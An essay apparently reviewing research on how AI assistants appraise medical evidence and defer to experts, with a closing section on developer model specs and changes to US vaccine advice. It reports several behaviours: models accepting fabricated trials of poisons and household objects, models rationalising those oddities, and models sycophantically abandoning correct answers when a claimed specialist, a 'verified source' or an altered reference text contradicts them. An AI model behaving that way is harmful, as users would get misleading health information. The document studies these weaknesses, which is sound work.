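An assistant with a search tool usually has some research to draw on. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would believe trials that couldn't be real. They took 203 MedEvidence questions with clear answers and replaced the treatment in both the questions and the trial reports. The replacements were made-up words such as "blirbex", real treatments (mostly for unrelated conditions), everyday objects such as a bowling ball or a SIM card, and dangerous substances such as mustard gas or a toxic dose of cocaine. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, answered the questions with and without the trial reports.

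Without the reports, the models were more likely to answer "uncertain" about the replacements than about the real treatments. With the reports, they largely gave the answers that the original trials supported. Following the trials is reasonable when the replacement is a made-up word, because a new drug's name may also mean nothing to a reader. But the models followed the trials of poisons about as readily as those of "blirbex". Even when the prompt asked for scepticism, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers was more than 13 percentage points higher for the replacements than for the real treatments.

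The models seldom questioned the reports in their written reasoning. With the trials supplied, up to 80% of responses about toxic substances gave no sign that anything was wrong. Some models explained the oddity away. One suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. Mo and colleagues also examined the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model as it read about a toaster used as a treatment. After about six mentions in the altered trials, its representation of "toaster" resembled that of a real treatment. Mentioning toasters in random medical sentences didn't have this effect. Adding a second model's warning that the evidence was implausible helped only slightly.

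Mo and colleagues acknowledge that models should normally stick to the documents they receive, and that it's unclear when they should depart from them. A user who asks what a set of trials found may only want a summary. But a competent reviewer summarising a trial of injected bowling balls would mention that the treatment is impossible.

Once the models had a trial to follow, their answers hardly reflected background knowledge, which is an extreme form of the fault that Blunt found in GRADE's handling of homeopathy trials. Few users will ask about mustard gas, but an assistant could easily find a fabricated trial of a supplement, or a user could paste one into the chat. Models are also influenced by estimates they are given. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) raised a previous risk estimate from 10% to 90% without changing the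 patients' data, and an 8-billion-parameter model's new estimate rose by 26 percentage points.

### Appraisal or repetition

When a model has no studies in front of it, it has to rely on what it learned in training. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, gives a reason to expect it to repeat whatever its training text mostly says. A language model first learns by imitation. Training adjusts it until its answers resemble those in the text as closely as possible, which Weisenthal writes as:

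π̂ = arg min KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the pattern of answers in the training text, π is a pattern the model could produce, and KL measures the difference between them. Training adjusts π to minimize this difference, and the formula has no term for whether patients got better.

Weisenthal's example is statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. A model trained mostly on online discussions of side effects would emphasise side effects. One trained mostly on physiology textbooks would emphasise how the drugs work, and one trained mostly on guidelines would repeat the guidelines. Developers then train the model further towards answers that people prefer, while keeping it close to what it learned by imitation. That doesn't solve the problem, because an answer can satisfy a user without improving a patient's health. If the people whose preferences shaped the model favoured lifestyle changes, it might recommend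 diet and exercise over statins, regardless of which works better.

The argument shows that training doesn't guarantee good appraisal, but a model might still learn to appraise evidence well. Training text includes systematic reviews and methodologists' criticisms of trials, and one way to predict such text well is to learn how the criticism works. Repeating the majority view can also give the right answer, since the experts who hold it may have appraised the evidence carefully. Finding out what models have learned requires testing them.

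Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, asked GPT-5 questions drawn from the abstracts of more than 8,500 Cochrane reviews, without showing it the abstracts. GPT-5 answered 67.8% correctly, but when choosing among five labels for the quality of the evidence, it was right only 38.8% of the time. Only 30% of its "no evidence" answers were correct. It also rarely identified the reviews that reported a discrepancy between trials and observational studies, so an assistant with this weakness could miss the conflicts it is supposed to handle.

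GPT-5's accuracy rose from 59% on the least-cited reviews to 79% on the most-cited ones, and the reviews' age didn't explain the difference. This would be expected if the model mainly repeats findings that appear often in its training text, but much-cited reviews may also reach clearer conclusions. GPT-4o wrote the questions and the correct answers. Wang and Chen checked 100 of them and found 86 fully consistent with the reviews.

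The models could distinguish stronger evidence from weaker to some degree. GPT-4o-mini rated the evidence behind American Heart Association recommendations on a scale of 1 to 5, and its ratings were in roughly the right order. Recommendations supported by several good trials averaged just over 4, and those supported by limited data or expert opinion averaged between 3.6 and 3.8. But a user who saw a 3.7 next to a 4.1 would be unlikely to guess that the first might be based on an expert's opinion and the second on several trials.

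These tests suggest that an assistant's answer can depend on what its search finds. If it has no studies to read, it may repeat the best-known finding, but a single contrary trial may be enough to change its answer. It can give either answer without weighing the trial against what specialists already know. A developer who tells an assistant to favour trials or experts therefore also needs to control its searches, for example by having it look for a systematic review and the current guideline whenever it finds a single trial.

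### Using evidence on real cases

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten more recent systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Every system correctly answered at least 311 of 319 multiple-choice questions about what guidelines recommend. The researchers also gave the systems 365 real laboratory reports without saying what was wrong with the patient, and scored the responses against checklists written by doctors. On average, the systems earned 77% of the points for identifying the relevant information, but only 16.5% for matching it to the right evidence and 16% for recommending what to do. The systems avoided most of the serious errors listed on the checklists.

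Some of the low scores reflect how answers were marked. A response earned the evidence points only if it stated the applicable rule and named a source, so a sound answer without a reference lost them. Two of the systems scored higher when the researchers asked them for longer answers. The materials were in Chinese, and results may differ in other languages. The test measured how well systems apply evidence to a patient, not how well they judge the quality of a study. Even so, near-perfect recall of guidelines was clearly a poor predictor of how well a system would use them.

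None of these tests included the strongest models available in late 2026, which may no longer have some of these weaknesses. The models that failed on MedEvidence and the altered trials were older or smaller, and the study of activations used no model larger than 70 billion parameters.

### Bias assessments and GRADE ratings

Models do better when someone breaks the appraisal into specific questions. Reviewers often judge a trial's risk of bias using a standard form that covers topics such as random assignment and missing data. An early test, *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, found only slight to fair agreement between the model and Cochrane's reviewers. ChatGPT-4o did better in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*. It agreed with reviewers on the overall judgement more often than some pairs of human reviewers agree with each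 other, but less often than the best pairs, who agree about 80% of the time.

*Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* reports that models matched Cochrane's overall judgement for 57.5% of trials when assessing the effect of being assigned to a treatment, and for 70% when assessing the effect of sticking to it. On individual parts of the risk-of-bias form, the models agreed with Cochrane 65% of the time on average and with the study's own reviewers 74% of the time. Because these rates differ, the two groups of human reviewers must have disagreed on some judgements, and some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable differences of opinion.

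Models do particularly well on yes-or-no questions. In *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment*, the best model judged the methods of systematic reviews with more than 80% accuracy on every item of a checklist. When the researchers repeated the assessment 60 times, the model always gave the same answers on 18 of the 27 items. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro checked how fully observational studies reported their methods and results. The models agreed completely with the human reviewers on standard formatting items but less on complex points of method, probably because they relied on surface features of the text.

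The most favourable result comes from *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026). On multiple-choice questions about cancer research papers, the models performed about as well as experts, and GPT-5 and its smaller version, GPT-5 Nano, agreed most with the experts' consensus. On questions that needed long written answers, the models agreed more with one another than with the experts, partly because their answers were longer and so more likely to overlap. Some recent models therefore come close to expert performance when they are given a paper and a specific question about it.

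A GRADE rating is harder because raters must also combine studies, choose a threshold and decide which flaws matter. Wang and Chen's result doesn't settle how well models do this, because GPT-5 had to name the published rating without seeing the evidence. *Large language models for systematic reviews* (2026) found that researchers who test models on review work often cautiously describe them as nearly ready for practical use. It also concluded that the field needs clearer reporting and stronger safeguards before anyone relies on them routinely.

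GRADE's developers are taking a more controlled approach. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz et al., 2026) describes GRADErater, a tool the GRADE Working Group is building to rate the certainty of evidence under human oversight. Its first version applies decision rules that GRADE experts have checked, and the group plans to add generative AI features. The Core GRADE team is developing its own AI tool, according to the EBHC Conference.

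Fixed rules can handle part of rating evidence. In the vasculitis example, a program could compare the confidence interval with the threshold and lower the rating the same way every time. But someone still has to choose the threshold, or notice that most participants in a vitamin D trial already had enough of the vitamin. An assistant could leave the arithmetic to the program and help with those judgements by answering specific questions about each paper, the kind of appraisal models have done best.

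## How AI models respond when an expert disagrees

An assistant that can't judge studies well might do better to rely on specialists, but this improves its answers only if it defers mostly when the specialists are right. Researchers have tested models by asking them a question and telling them that someone favours a different answer. Most were looking for authority bias, a tendency to change an answer because of who disagrees, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

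### When changing answers helps

A changed answer can fix a mistake or create one, so counting changed answers doesn't show whether the disagreement helped. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, give an exact rule for yes/no questions. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of its answers right at first. After hearing a disagreement, it changes a share *h* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones. With only two possible answers, every changed answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The model therefore gains (1 − a) × b and loses a × h, and its accuracy rises only if:

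b ÷ h > a ÷ (1 − a)

If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, changing its answers when an expert disagrees will raise its accuracy only if it is more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one. If it changes 10% of its right answers and corrects 50% of its wrong ones, it loses nine right answers and gains five, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. If it changes more than a ninth of its right answers, it loses accuracy even if it corrects all ten mistakes.

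### An expert who gives no reasons

Tang and Lin used 1,989 yes/no questions: 890 about biomedical research, 299 about scientific claims and 800 about contracts. Each came with an excerpt, such as a research abstract, that was meant to settle the answer. After a model answered, the researchers gave it three follow-up prompts, each containing the question, the excerpt and its first answer. One only asked the model to reconsider. Another said that a second AI assistant had given the opposite answer. The third also described that assistant as specialised in the field. The second assistant was fictional and gave no reasons.

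The table shows how the models responded when the specialised assistant disagreed. The last four models are newer and answered only 250 questions, with differently worded prompts, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of the first five.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Ratio | Ratio needed | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
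| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.0% | 7.1% | 16.0% | 2.3 | 9.0 | −4.8 |
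| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8% | 4.4% | 13.0% | 2.9 | 8.8 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.2 | +0.4 |

Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough to avoid losing accuracy. When the expert was right, the three commercial models in the main group changed their answers only about a quarter of the time. The two small open models accepted more than 60% of correct challenges, so they lost the least accuracy in that group.

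The expert label only partly explains why models abandon correct answers when someone disagrees. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers when the dissenter was anonymous and 16.9% when the dissenter was a specialist, and the label lowered its accuracy by 5.2 points. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the problem was mostly being contradicted at all. Claude abandoned 22.0% of its correct answers when the dissenter was anonymous, and the label made no clear difference to its accuracy. Gemini was 2.4 points more accurate with the label than without it.

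### The same argument from two sources

Because real experts usually give reasons, Tang and Lin ran a further test on about 250 questions in which the dissenter gave a two-sentence argument, written by GPT-4o-mini from the excerpt. Describing the dissenter as a specialist instead of leaving them anonymous raised the share of changed answers by 4.8 points for GPT-4o-mini, 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the four newer models together, the increase was 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.3). This is the study's best evidence of authority bias, because the two versions differed only in the sentence describing the source.

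The arguments seem to have mattered much more than the label "specialist". When the specialist gave an argument, GPT-4o-mini corrected 70.0% of its mistakes but also abandoned 27.7% of its right answers, and its accuracy fell by nearly 20 points. An assistant that keeps its answer when told only that a specialist disagrees may still change it when given a short, plausible but mistaken explanation.

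Tang and Lin also told models to change an answer only if the excerpt supported the change. When the dissenter gave no argument, three commercial models together abandoned 76 right answers with this instruction, down from 171 without it, and corrected 45 mistakes, up from 39. When the dissenter gave an argument, only Claude Sonnet 4 clearly abandoned fewer right answers with the instruction, 20.2% instead of 24.7%.

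### The exception

Claude Opus 4.8 changed only 7 of its 249 answers when the specialist disagreed without giving reasons. Four changes fixed mistakes and three created them, for a net gain of one correct answer. The model changed the same shares of right and wrong answers when the researchers merely asked it to reconsider, so the specialist's opinion had no visible effect. It kept 23 of its 27 mistakes even though a specialist was correctly contradicting it. The model avoided harm by ignoring the specialist, so this result doesn't show that it can tell when a specialist is right.

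The model did respond to arguments. When the specialist gave one, the model corrected 6 of its 27 mistakes but gave up 11 of its 221 right answers, leaving it with five fewer right answers overall. Some of these changes may be unrelated to the argument, because the researchers had collected the first answers about two months earlier.

### Influence rises with rank

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested whether models distinguish between levels of expertise. They gave 11 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, exam questions in algebra, law and medicine. Below each question they added a line saying which answer a particular person thought was correct. In medicine the person was a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician, and the suggested answer was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

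The clearest results came from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on a set of medical exam questions. Without any suggestion, it got 54.3% right.

| Who suggested the answer | Accuracy change, correct suggestion | Accuracy change, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
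| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

When a physician suggested an answer, the model was right about 92% of the time if the suggestion was correct and 19% of the time if it was wrong. The model also became more confident in its answers when the physician was wrong. A correct suggestion from a first-year student lowered the model's accuracy.

Mammen and colleagues treat this as a vulnerability, but their figures also support some deference. Suggestions from a physician who was right more than about 48% of the time would have improved this model's accuracy, because correct suggestions raised it slightly more than wrong ones lowered it. Most physicians would probably do better than that on exam questions.

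The pattern was less regular in other models. For Qwen 2.5 14B, a wrong suggestion from a first-year student raised accuracy on the same exam by 18 points, which is hard to explain as deference or as sensible distrust. Some models scored close to chance before any suggestion. The researchers read each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the options, without letting it write any reasoning, so the tests don't show how a model would behave if it could work through the question. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) found the same gradient on medical questions in three small models, and reported that step-by-step reasoning only partly restored the right answer.

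### Groups of experts and other models

An assistant is more likely to encounter a group of experts than a lone dissenter. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models how a group of friends, experts or other language models had answered a yes/no question. The group had one, three, five or nine members, who all gave the same answer, and it was right half the time. The questions tested reading comprehension, reasoning and moral judgement.

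| Question type | Followed nine wrong experts | Followed nine wrong language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as other language models, and larger groups had more influence than smaller ones. In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. The tested models kept their original answers at least 87% of the time. When they changed their answers, they moved towards a human expert in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the type of question, but towards a friend in only 28% to 40%.

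Agreement can sway a model even without expertise. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small open models the answers of six invented colleagues. The models gave up 15.6% of their right answers when the colleagues were split, and 62.9% when all six agreed on the same wrong answer. When all six agreed on the right answer, the share of mistakes the models corrected rose by less, from 32.7% to 51.5%. The two effects aren't quite comparable, because the questions the models had got wrong were probably harder. Calling a colleague "team leader" had less effect than agreement among the six, but a team leader isn't necessarily an expert.

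### When a model should give way

The experts in these tests were much less reliable than real ones. Tang and Lin's expert always contradicted the model, so if the model was right 90% of the time, the expert was right 10% of the time. The model had no way of knowing this. Tang and Lin acknowledge that an expert label can be a good reason to change an answer.

Bayes' rule shows how good the expert has to be. Suppose a model is 90% sure of a yes/no answer, and an expert who is right 95% of the time disagrees. If their errors are independent, there are two possibilities:

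- the model is right and the expert is wrong: 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045
- the model is wrong and the expert is right: 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095

A model that is 90% confident in its answer to a yes/no question should change that answer if an expert who is right 95% of the time disagrees. Assuming their errors are independent, the chance that the model is right falls to 0.045 ÷ 0.140, or 32%. If the expert were right only 70% of the time, the model's chance of being right would still be 79%, so it should keep its answer. On a yes/no question, the model should change its answer only when the expert's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

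This also affects how the break-even rule applies outside the laboratory, because *a* is the model's accuracy on the questions where someone disagrees. In Tang and Lin's study someone disagreed with every answer, but a good expert would mostly contradict the wrong ones. With the 95% expert, *a* falls from 90% to 32%, the ratio needed falls from 9 to about 0.5, and a model that always gave way would become more accurate. The study is therefore a good guide to the harm an unreliable or dishonest source could do, but it overstates the harm from listening to a competent one.

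In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) told models how accurate an adviser was, from chance level up to 100%, and compared the models' updated confidence with what Bayes' rule would give. The models, which included Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted them compared with advice that agreed. Gemma 3 also changed its answer less often when it could see its first answer (13.1% of the time) than when the researchers had hidden it (32.5%).

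Some newer models defer more often to a source described as highly reliable. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) attributed a wrong option to a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up 2.6%, 2.1% and 20.3% of its right answers, and Gemma 4 gave up 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6%. GPT-5.4 changed little, and Qwen3 gave up about 27% whatever the number. When no number was given, the four models gave up 41.1% of their right answers if the source was "a subject expert" and 12.5% if it was "most people". These were multiple-choice questions, and the models had to answer without reasoning at length.

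Models can also defer to an unsupported claim of authority. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a note saying that a "verified source" supported a wrong answer to a trivia question. All but one of the eight models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then abandoned between 45% and 88% of their right answers. Most of the models yielded less often to a user who claimed to be an expert, so developers can't assume that an assistant trained to resist pressure from users will also resist a false claim on a web page. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) altered reference texts to mislead models and found that larger models could be worse at resisting them.

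### Testing correction as well as resistance

A model could pass a test of resistance to wrong suggestions by never changing its answer, so researchers also need to measure how often it accepts a valid correction. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) measured both in ten models, using four-option questions and suggestions from a user. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted 99.8% of correct suggestions but gave up 47.6% of its right answers when the suggestion was wrong. SmolLM3, a small open model, accepted every suggestion, right or wrong. GPT-4o accepted 79.9% of correct suggestions and gave up only 8.3% of its right answers.

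GPT-4o was right 83.3% of the time at first, so it needed a ratio of about 5 to gain accuracy, and it reached 9.6. GPT-4o-mini needed 3.8 and reached 8.1, even though it did badly in Tang and Lin's study. The studies differed in their questions, prompts and sources of disagreement, and it isn't clear which difference mattered, so developers can't treat a model's result on one such test as a fixed trait.

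### What a test of real consensus would need

None of these studies tested how a model responds when a field's consensus conflicts with a body of evidence. A single assistant described as "specialized in medicine" isn't a consensus, and a prompt that cites nine experts doesn't show whether they reached their views independently. In Tang and Lin's study, the right answer was also in the excerpt, so a model could do well by ignoring the expert and reading carefully. On a contested medical question, specialists may know of a flaw in a trial that its abstract doesn't mention, so a model that ignored them and relied on the abstract could reach the wrong answer.

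*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) cites a study in which models rarely followed wrong peers on questions they could answer themselves, but almost always followed peers on questions that nobody could answer. If that holds in medicine, expert opinion may influence models most on the questions where that opinion is hardest to check.

A better test would use actual disputes. For each one, the model would get the main trials or a systematic review, along with a dated survey of specialists or a guideline that explains its reasons. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) comes closer to this than the other studies. It had users dispute key messages from two US national climate assessments, and sometimes gave the model the evidence. But the pressure came from the user, and the evidence and the experts agreed.

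The researchers would also need to know which side turned out to be right. Past medical reversals could supply cases in which a trial correctly contradicted established practice. For balance, the test should include surprising trials that later reviews contradicted, such as the 19 that Herrera-Perez and colleagues dropped from their catalogue. Models may have read about these outcomes in training, so the researchers should preferably use disputes settled after a model's training ended, or record its answers to current disputes and wait for those to be settled.

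They should then vary the evidence and the consensus separately, for example by changing the size of the trial, the share of specialists who agree (95% or 60%), and whether the specialists formed their view before or after reading the trial. As in the earlier worked example, a model that weighs both sources should move furthest from the consensus when the trial is strong and the specialists haven't yet considered it.

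The test would also have to be large. A model that is right 90% of the time makes only 25 mistakes in 250 questions, which is too few to show how often it accepts correction. It would have to answer 1,000 questions to make 100 mistakes, which would give that rate a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

Finally, the model should write a full answer instead of choosing yes or no. An assistant could keep its estimate of a treatment's effect, lower its stated certainty, and tell the user that most specialists disagree and why. That might be the best response, but every test described here would count it as ignoring the experts.

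## What developers tell assistants to do, and how assistants answer contested questions

Developers publish documents on how their assistants should behave, and some use these documents to train their models. None of the main developers tells an assistant to follow a formal ranking of evidence or simply to defer to experts. Their documents use general terms such as "evidence" and "consensus", which give clear guidance only when the evidence and the consensus agree.

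### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published the current instructions for its assistant, Claude, in January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes them as a crucial part of training but warns that Claude's answers may not always follow them. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this puts it at odds with "official scientific or government bodies", and to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to".

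This is closest to the policy of weighing all the evidence. Askell and Carlsmith don't rank types of study or define "good reason", so much depends on how Claude interprets the phrase. Suppose Claude finds a large trial that contradicts a guideline. If the trial alone counts as a good reason, Claude will sometimes disagree with specialists who have already read it and found a flaw. If qualified people must also share the doubt, as Levy would require, Claude will rarely disagree with a field that isn't already divided.

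The instruction also relies on the model's ability to distinguish strong evidence from weak. The models tested on MedEvidence often answered "no difference" when the reviewers had concluded that the effect was uncertain. Telling a model with that fault to favor the evidence over an official body's position could make its answers worse.

Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be even-handed on political topics. It should present several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking, but stay accurate on sensitive subjects and not give vague answers to avoid controversy. Whether vaccines cause autism is a factual question that has become political, and under these instructions Claude should still treat it as factual, because political disagreement doesn't remove a consensus among researchers.

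Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules. They concede that rules work better when mistakes do serious harm, when a model's judgement may be unreliable, or when people have a reason to manipulate the model. Medical evidence arguably meets all three conditions. They leave room for Anthropic to give Claude more specific guidelines on medical advice, which could include a rule for reporting the certainty of evidence.

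### OpenAI's two measures

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tells its models in its *Model Spec* (2025) to give each significant view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". A view's acceptance and its evidential support can differ, and guidance is most needed when they do.

Suppose 80% of surgeons recommend an operation because of their experience, and the other 20% oppose it because a large, well-run trial found it no better than a sham. An assistant that weighted views by their acceptance among surgeons would devote four-fifths of its answer to the case for operating, while one that weighted them by evidential support would devote most of it to the trial. An assistant might compromise by giving each side half, but that matches neither measure and would look like false balance. It could instead state separately that most surgeons recommend the operation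 and that the best trial found no benefit.

The phrase also leaves open whose acceptance counts. A claim can be official policy and popular with the public even though few specialists accept it.

OpenAI has since published a new version of the document, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that it has reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new and old versions "philosophically and practically similar", but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A conflict between a good trial and a professional consensus is one of those difficult cases.

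### Google, xAI and the US government

In its guidelines for the Gemini app, Google says the app should avoid harmful medical claims that conflict with established consensus or with evidence-based practice. Taken literally, this could rule out both sides when consensus and evidence conflict. For example, stroke guidelines still recommended compression stockings after a new trial found that they didn't prevent clots, so either answer about whether the stockings worked would have conflicted with the trial or the stroke guidelines.

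xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published some of the instructions for its assistant, Grok, in May 2025. They told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or the media. That could help when experts have merely copied one another. But a model that doubts mainstream sources more than their challengers has a bias of its own.

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. In December the White House budget office told agencies how to write both principles into their contracts.

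Few people would object to the wording, but someone has to decide when reliable information is contradictory. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) buys AI models and is also a party to the dispute over vaccines. An official there could mark down a model for failing to acknowledge uncertainty on a question that most specialists consider settled.

### How US vaccine advice changed

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became US health secretary in February 2025. The post put him in charge of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which issues the national vaccine schedule. The table summarises the main changes over the next year.

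| Date | Change | Officials' reasons | Critics' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Kennedy withdrew the advice that healthy children and healthy pregnant women get Covid vaccines | Too little clinical data supported repeat doses for healthy children | Babies and pregnant women have a higher risk of severe illness |
| June 2025 | Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee | Conflicts of interest had damaged public trust | Members already disclosed their interests, and some replacements were known critics of vaccines |
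| November 2025 | The CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism | Studies hadn't ruled out a link | Large studies had found no link |
| December 2025 | The CDC stopped advising a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby | Babies whose mothers test negative have little risk | Testing misses some infected mothers, and about 90% of infected newborns develop chronic infection |
| January 2026 | The CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children | Other wealthy countries recommend fewer | Those countries have different health systems and disease risks |

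Axios (2026) reported that the January schedule recommended 11 vaccines for all children, down from 17 before Trump's second term, and resembled Denmark's schedule. The CDC still recommended other vaccines, such as the hepatitis A vaccine, for children at high risk, or left the choice to parents and doctors.

The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional society for US children's doctors, published its own schedule and kept recommending most of what the CDC had dropped. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint vaccine advice. Florida announced a plan to end its vaccine mandates.

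Some of the changes also made it harder to tell what the official advice was. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported that Kennedy said Covid boosters would remain available to anyone who wanted one after consulting a doctor. For many people this meant off-label prescribing, where a doctor prescribes a product for a use the FDA hasn't approved. Earlier boosters had needed no prescription, and some doctors and pharmacists were reluctant to provide the new ones this way. An assistant that told a healthy 30-year-old only that boosters were "available" would have been accurate but not very helpful.

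Officials defended the new schedule mostly by citing the practice of other countries, which is a form of consensus. They reasonably pointed out that wealthy countries' schedules differ and that children in Denmark are healthy. But schedules also depend on local conditions, much as California's results with small classes depended on its supply of teachers. Denmark has about six million people, universal health care and near-complete testing for hepatitis B in pregnancy. A country that misses more infected mothers would benefit more from vaccinating every newborn.

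The evidence ranking doesn't settle the hepatitis B question either. Both sides accept that vaccinating the babies of infected mothers at birth cut infections by about 70% in randomised trials. They disagree about babies whose mothers test negative, for whom those trials are indirect evidence, and about how large a risk must be to justify a routine injection.

An assistant asked about any of these changes should name the body behind each recommendation and give its date. Citing the CDC doesn't reassure everyone. In a KFF poll, only 46% of the public were confident that federal health agencies would ensure vaccines were safe and effective, and 34% were confident that the agencies would act independently. Those figures measure trust, not whether a particular recommendation is right.

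### "Not ruled out"

The CDC's page on autism used to say that studies showed no link with vaccines. The new text stated that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim". An HHS spokesman, Andrew Nixon, said the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science", Axios (2025) reported. The page kept its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and a note explaining that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy, a doctor who supports vaccination. Kennedy had made that agreement during his confirmation.

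Trump's May 2025 order on gold standard science defines the term by nine qualities, such as reproducibility, openness about error and freedom from conflicts of interest. It doesn't rank randomised trials above observational studies, although "gold standard" may suggest such trials.

The best evidence concerns the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. In a 2021 Cochrane review, Di Pietrantonj and colleagues pooled two observational studies of about 1.2 million children. The risk of autism in vaccinated children was 0.93 times the risk in unvaccinated children (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.01). The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate, so in GRADE's wording, the vaccine likely has little to no effect on autism.

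A study can rule out only effects above a certain size. If 30 in 1,000 children would be diagnosed with autism without the vaccine, the top of the interval allows for 0.3 more cases per 1,000. Confounding could still hide a larger effect, for example if parents who already had an autistic child avoided the vaccine. But the larger of the two Danish studies also found no increase among children with autistic siblings.

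Officials have a stronger case on some other infant vaccines. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, found the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Specialists who say that vaccines in general don't cause autism are therefore partly extrapolating. They rely on the MMR studies, research on children's total exposure to vaccines, and evidence that autism begins to develop before birth.

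An assistant could explain this without treating the question as evenly balanced. It could say that the MMR vaccine very probably doesn't cause autism, that researchers have studied some other infant vaccines less directly, and that no good study shows that any of them causes it. The CDC's text instead made a lack of evidence on some vaccines sound like a reason to doubt the findings on all of them.

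### Demands for placebo trials

In May 2025 HHS said it would require placebo-controlled trials for all new vaccines before approval. Kennedy has argued that almost none of the vaccines on the childhood schedule were tested against an inert placebo, such as salt water. Parents who hear this may conclude that nobody knows whether the vaccines are safe.

Cassidy replied at a Senate hearing that the rotavirus, measles and HPV vaccines had all been tested in placebo trials. The first polio vaccine was also tested this way. In 1954 researchers gave the vaccine to about 200,000 American children and a placebo to about as many others. They counted 33 cases of paralytic polio in the vaccine group and 115 in the placebo group.

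Kennedy's complaint is partly right, because "placebo" can mean different things. In some trials, the control group received another vaccine, or an injection with the same added ingredients as the vaccine being tested. Such a trial can't detect a harm that both injections cause. Researchers also often compare a new version of a vaccine with the old one, because a placebo would leave children unprotected against a preventable disease.

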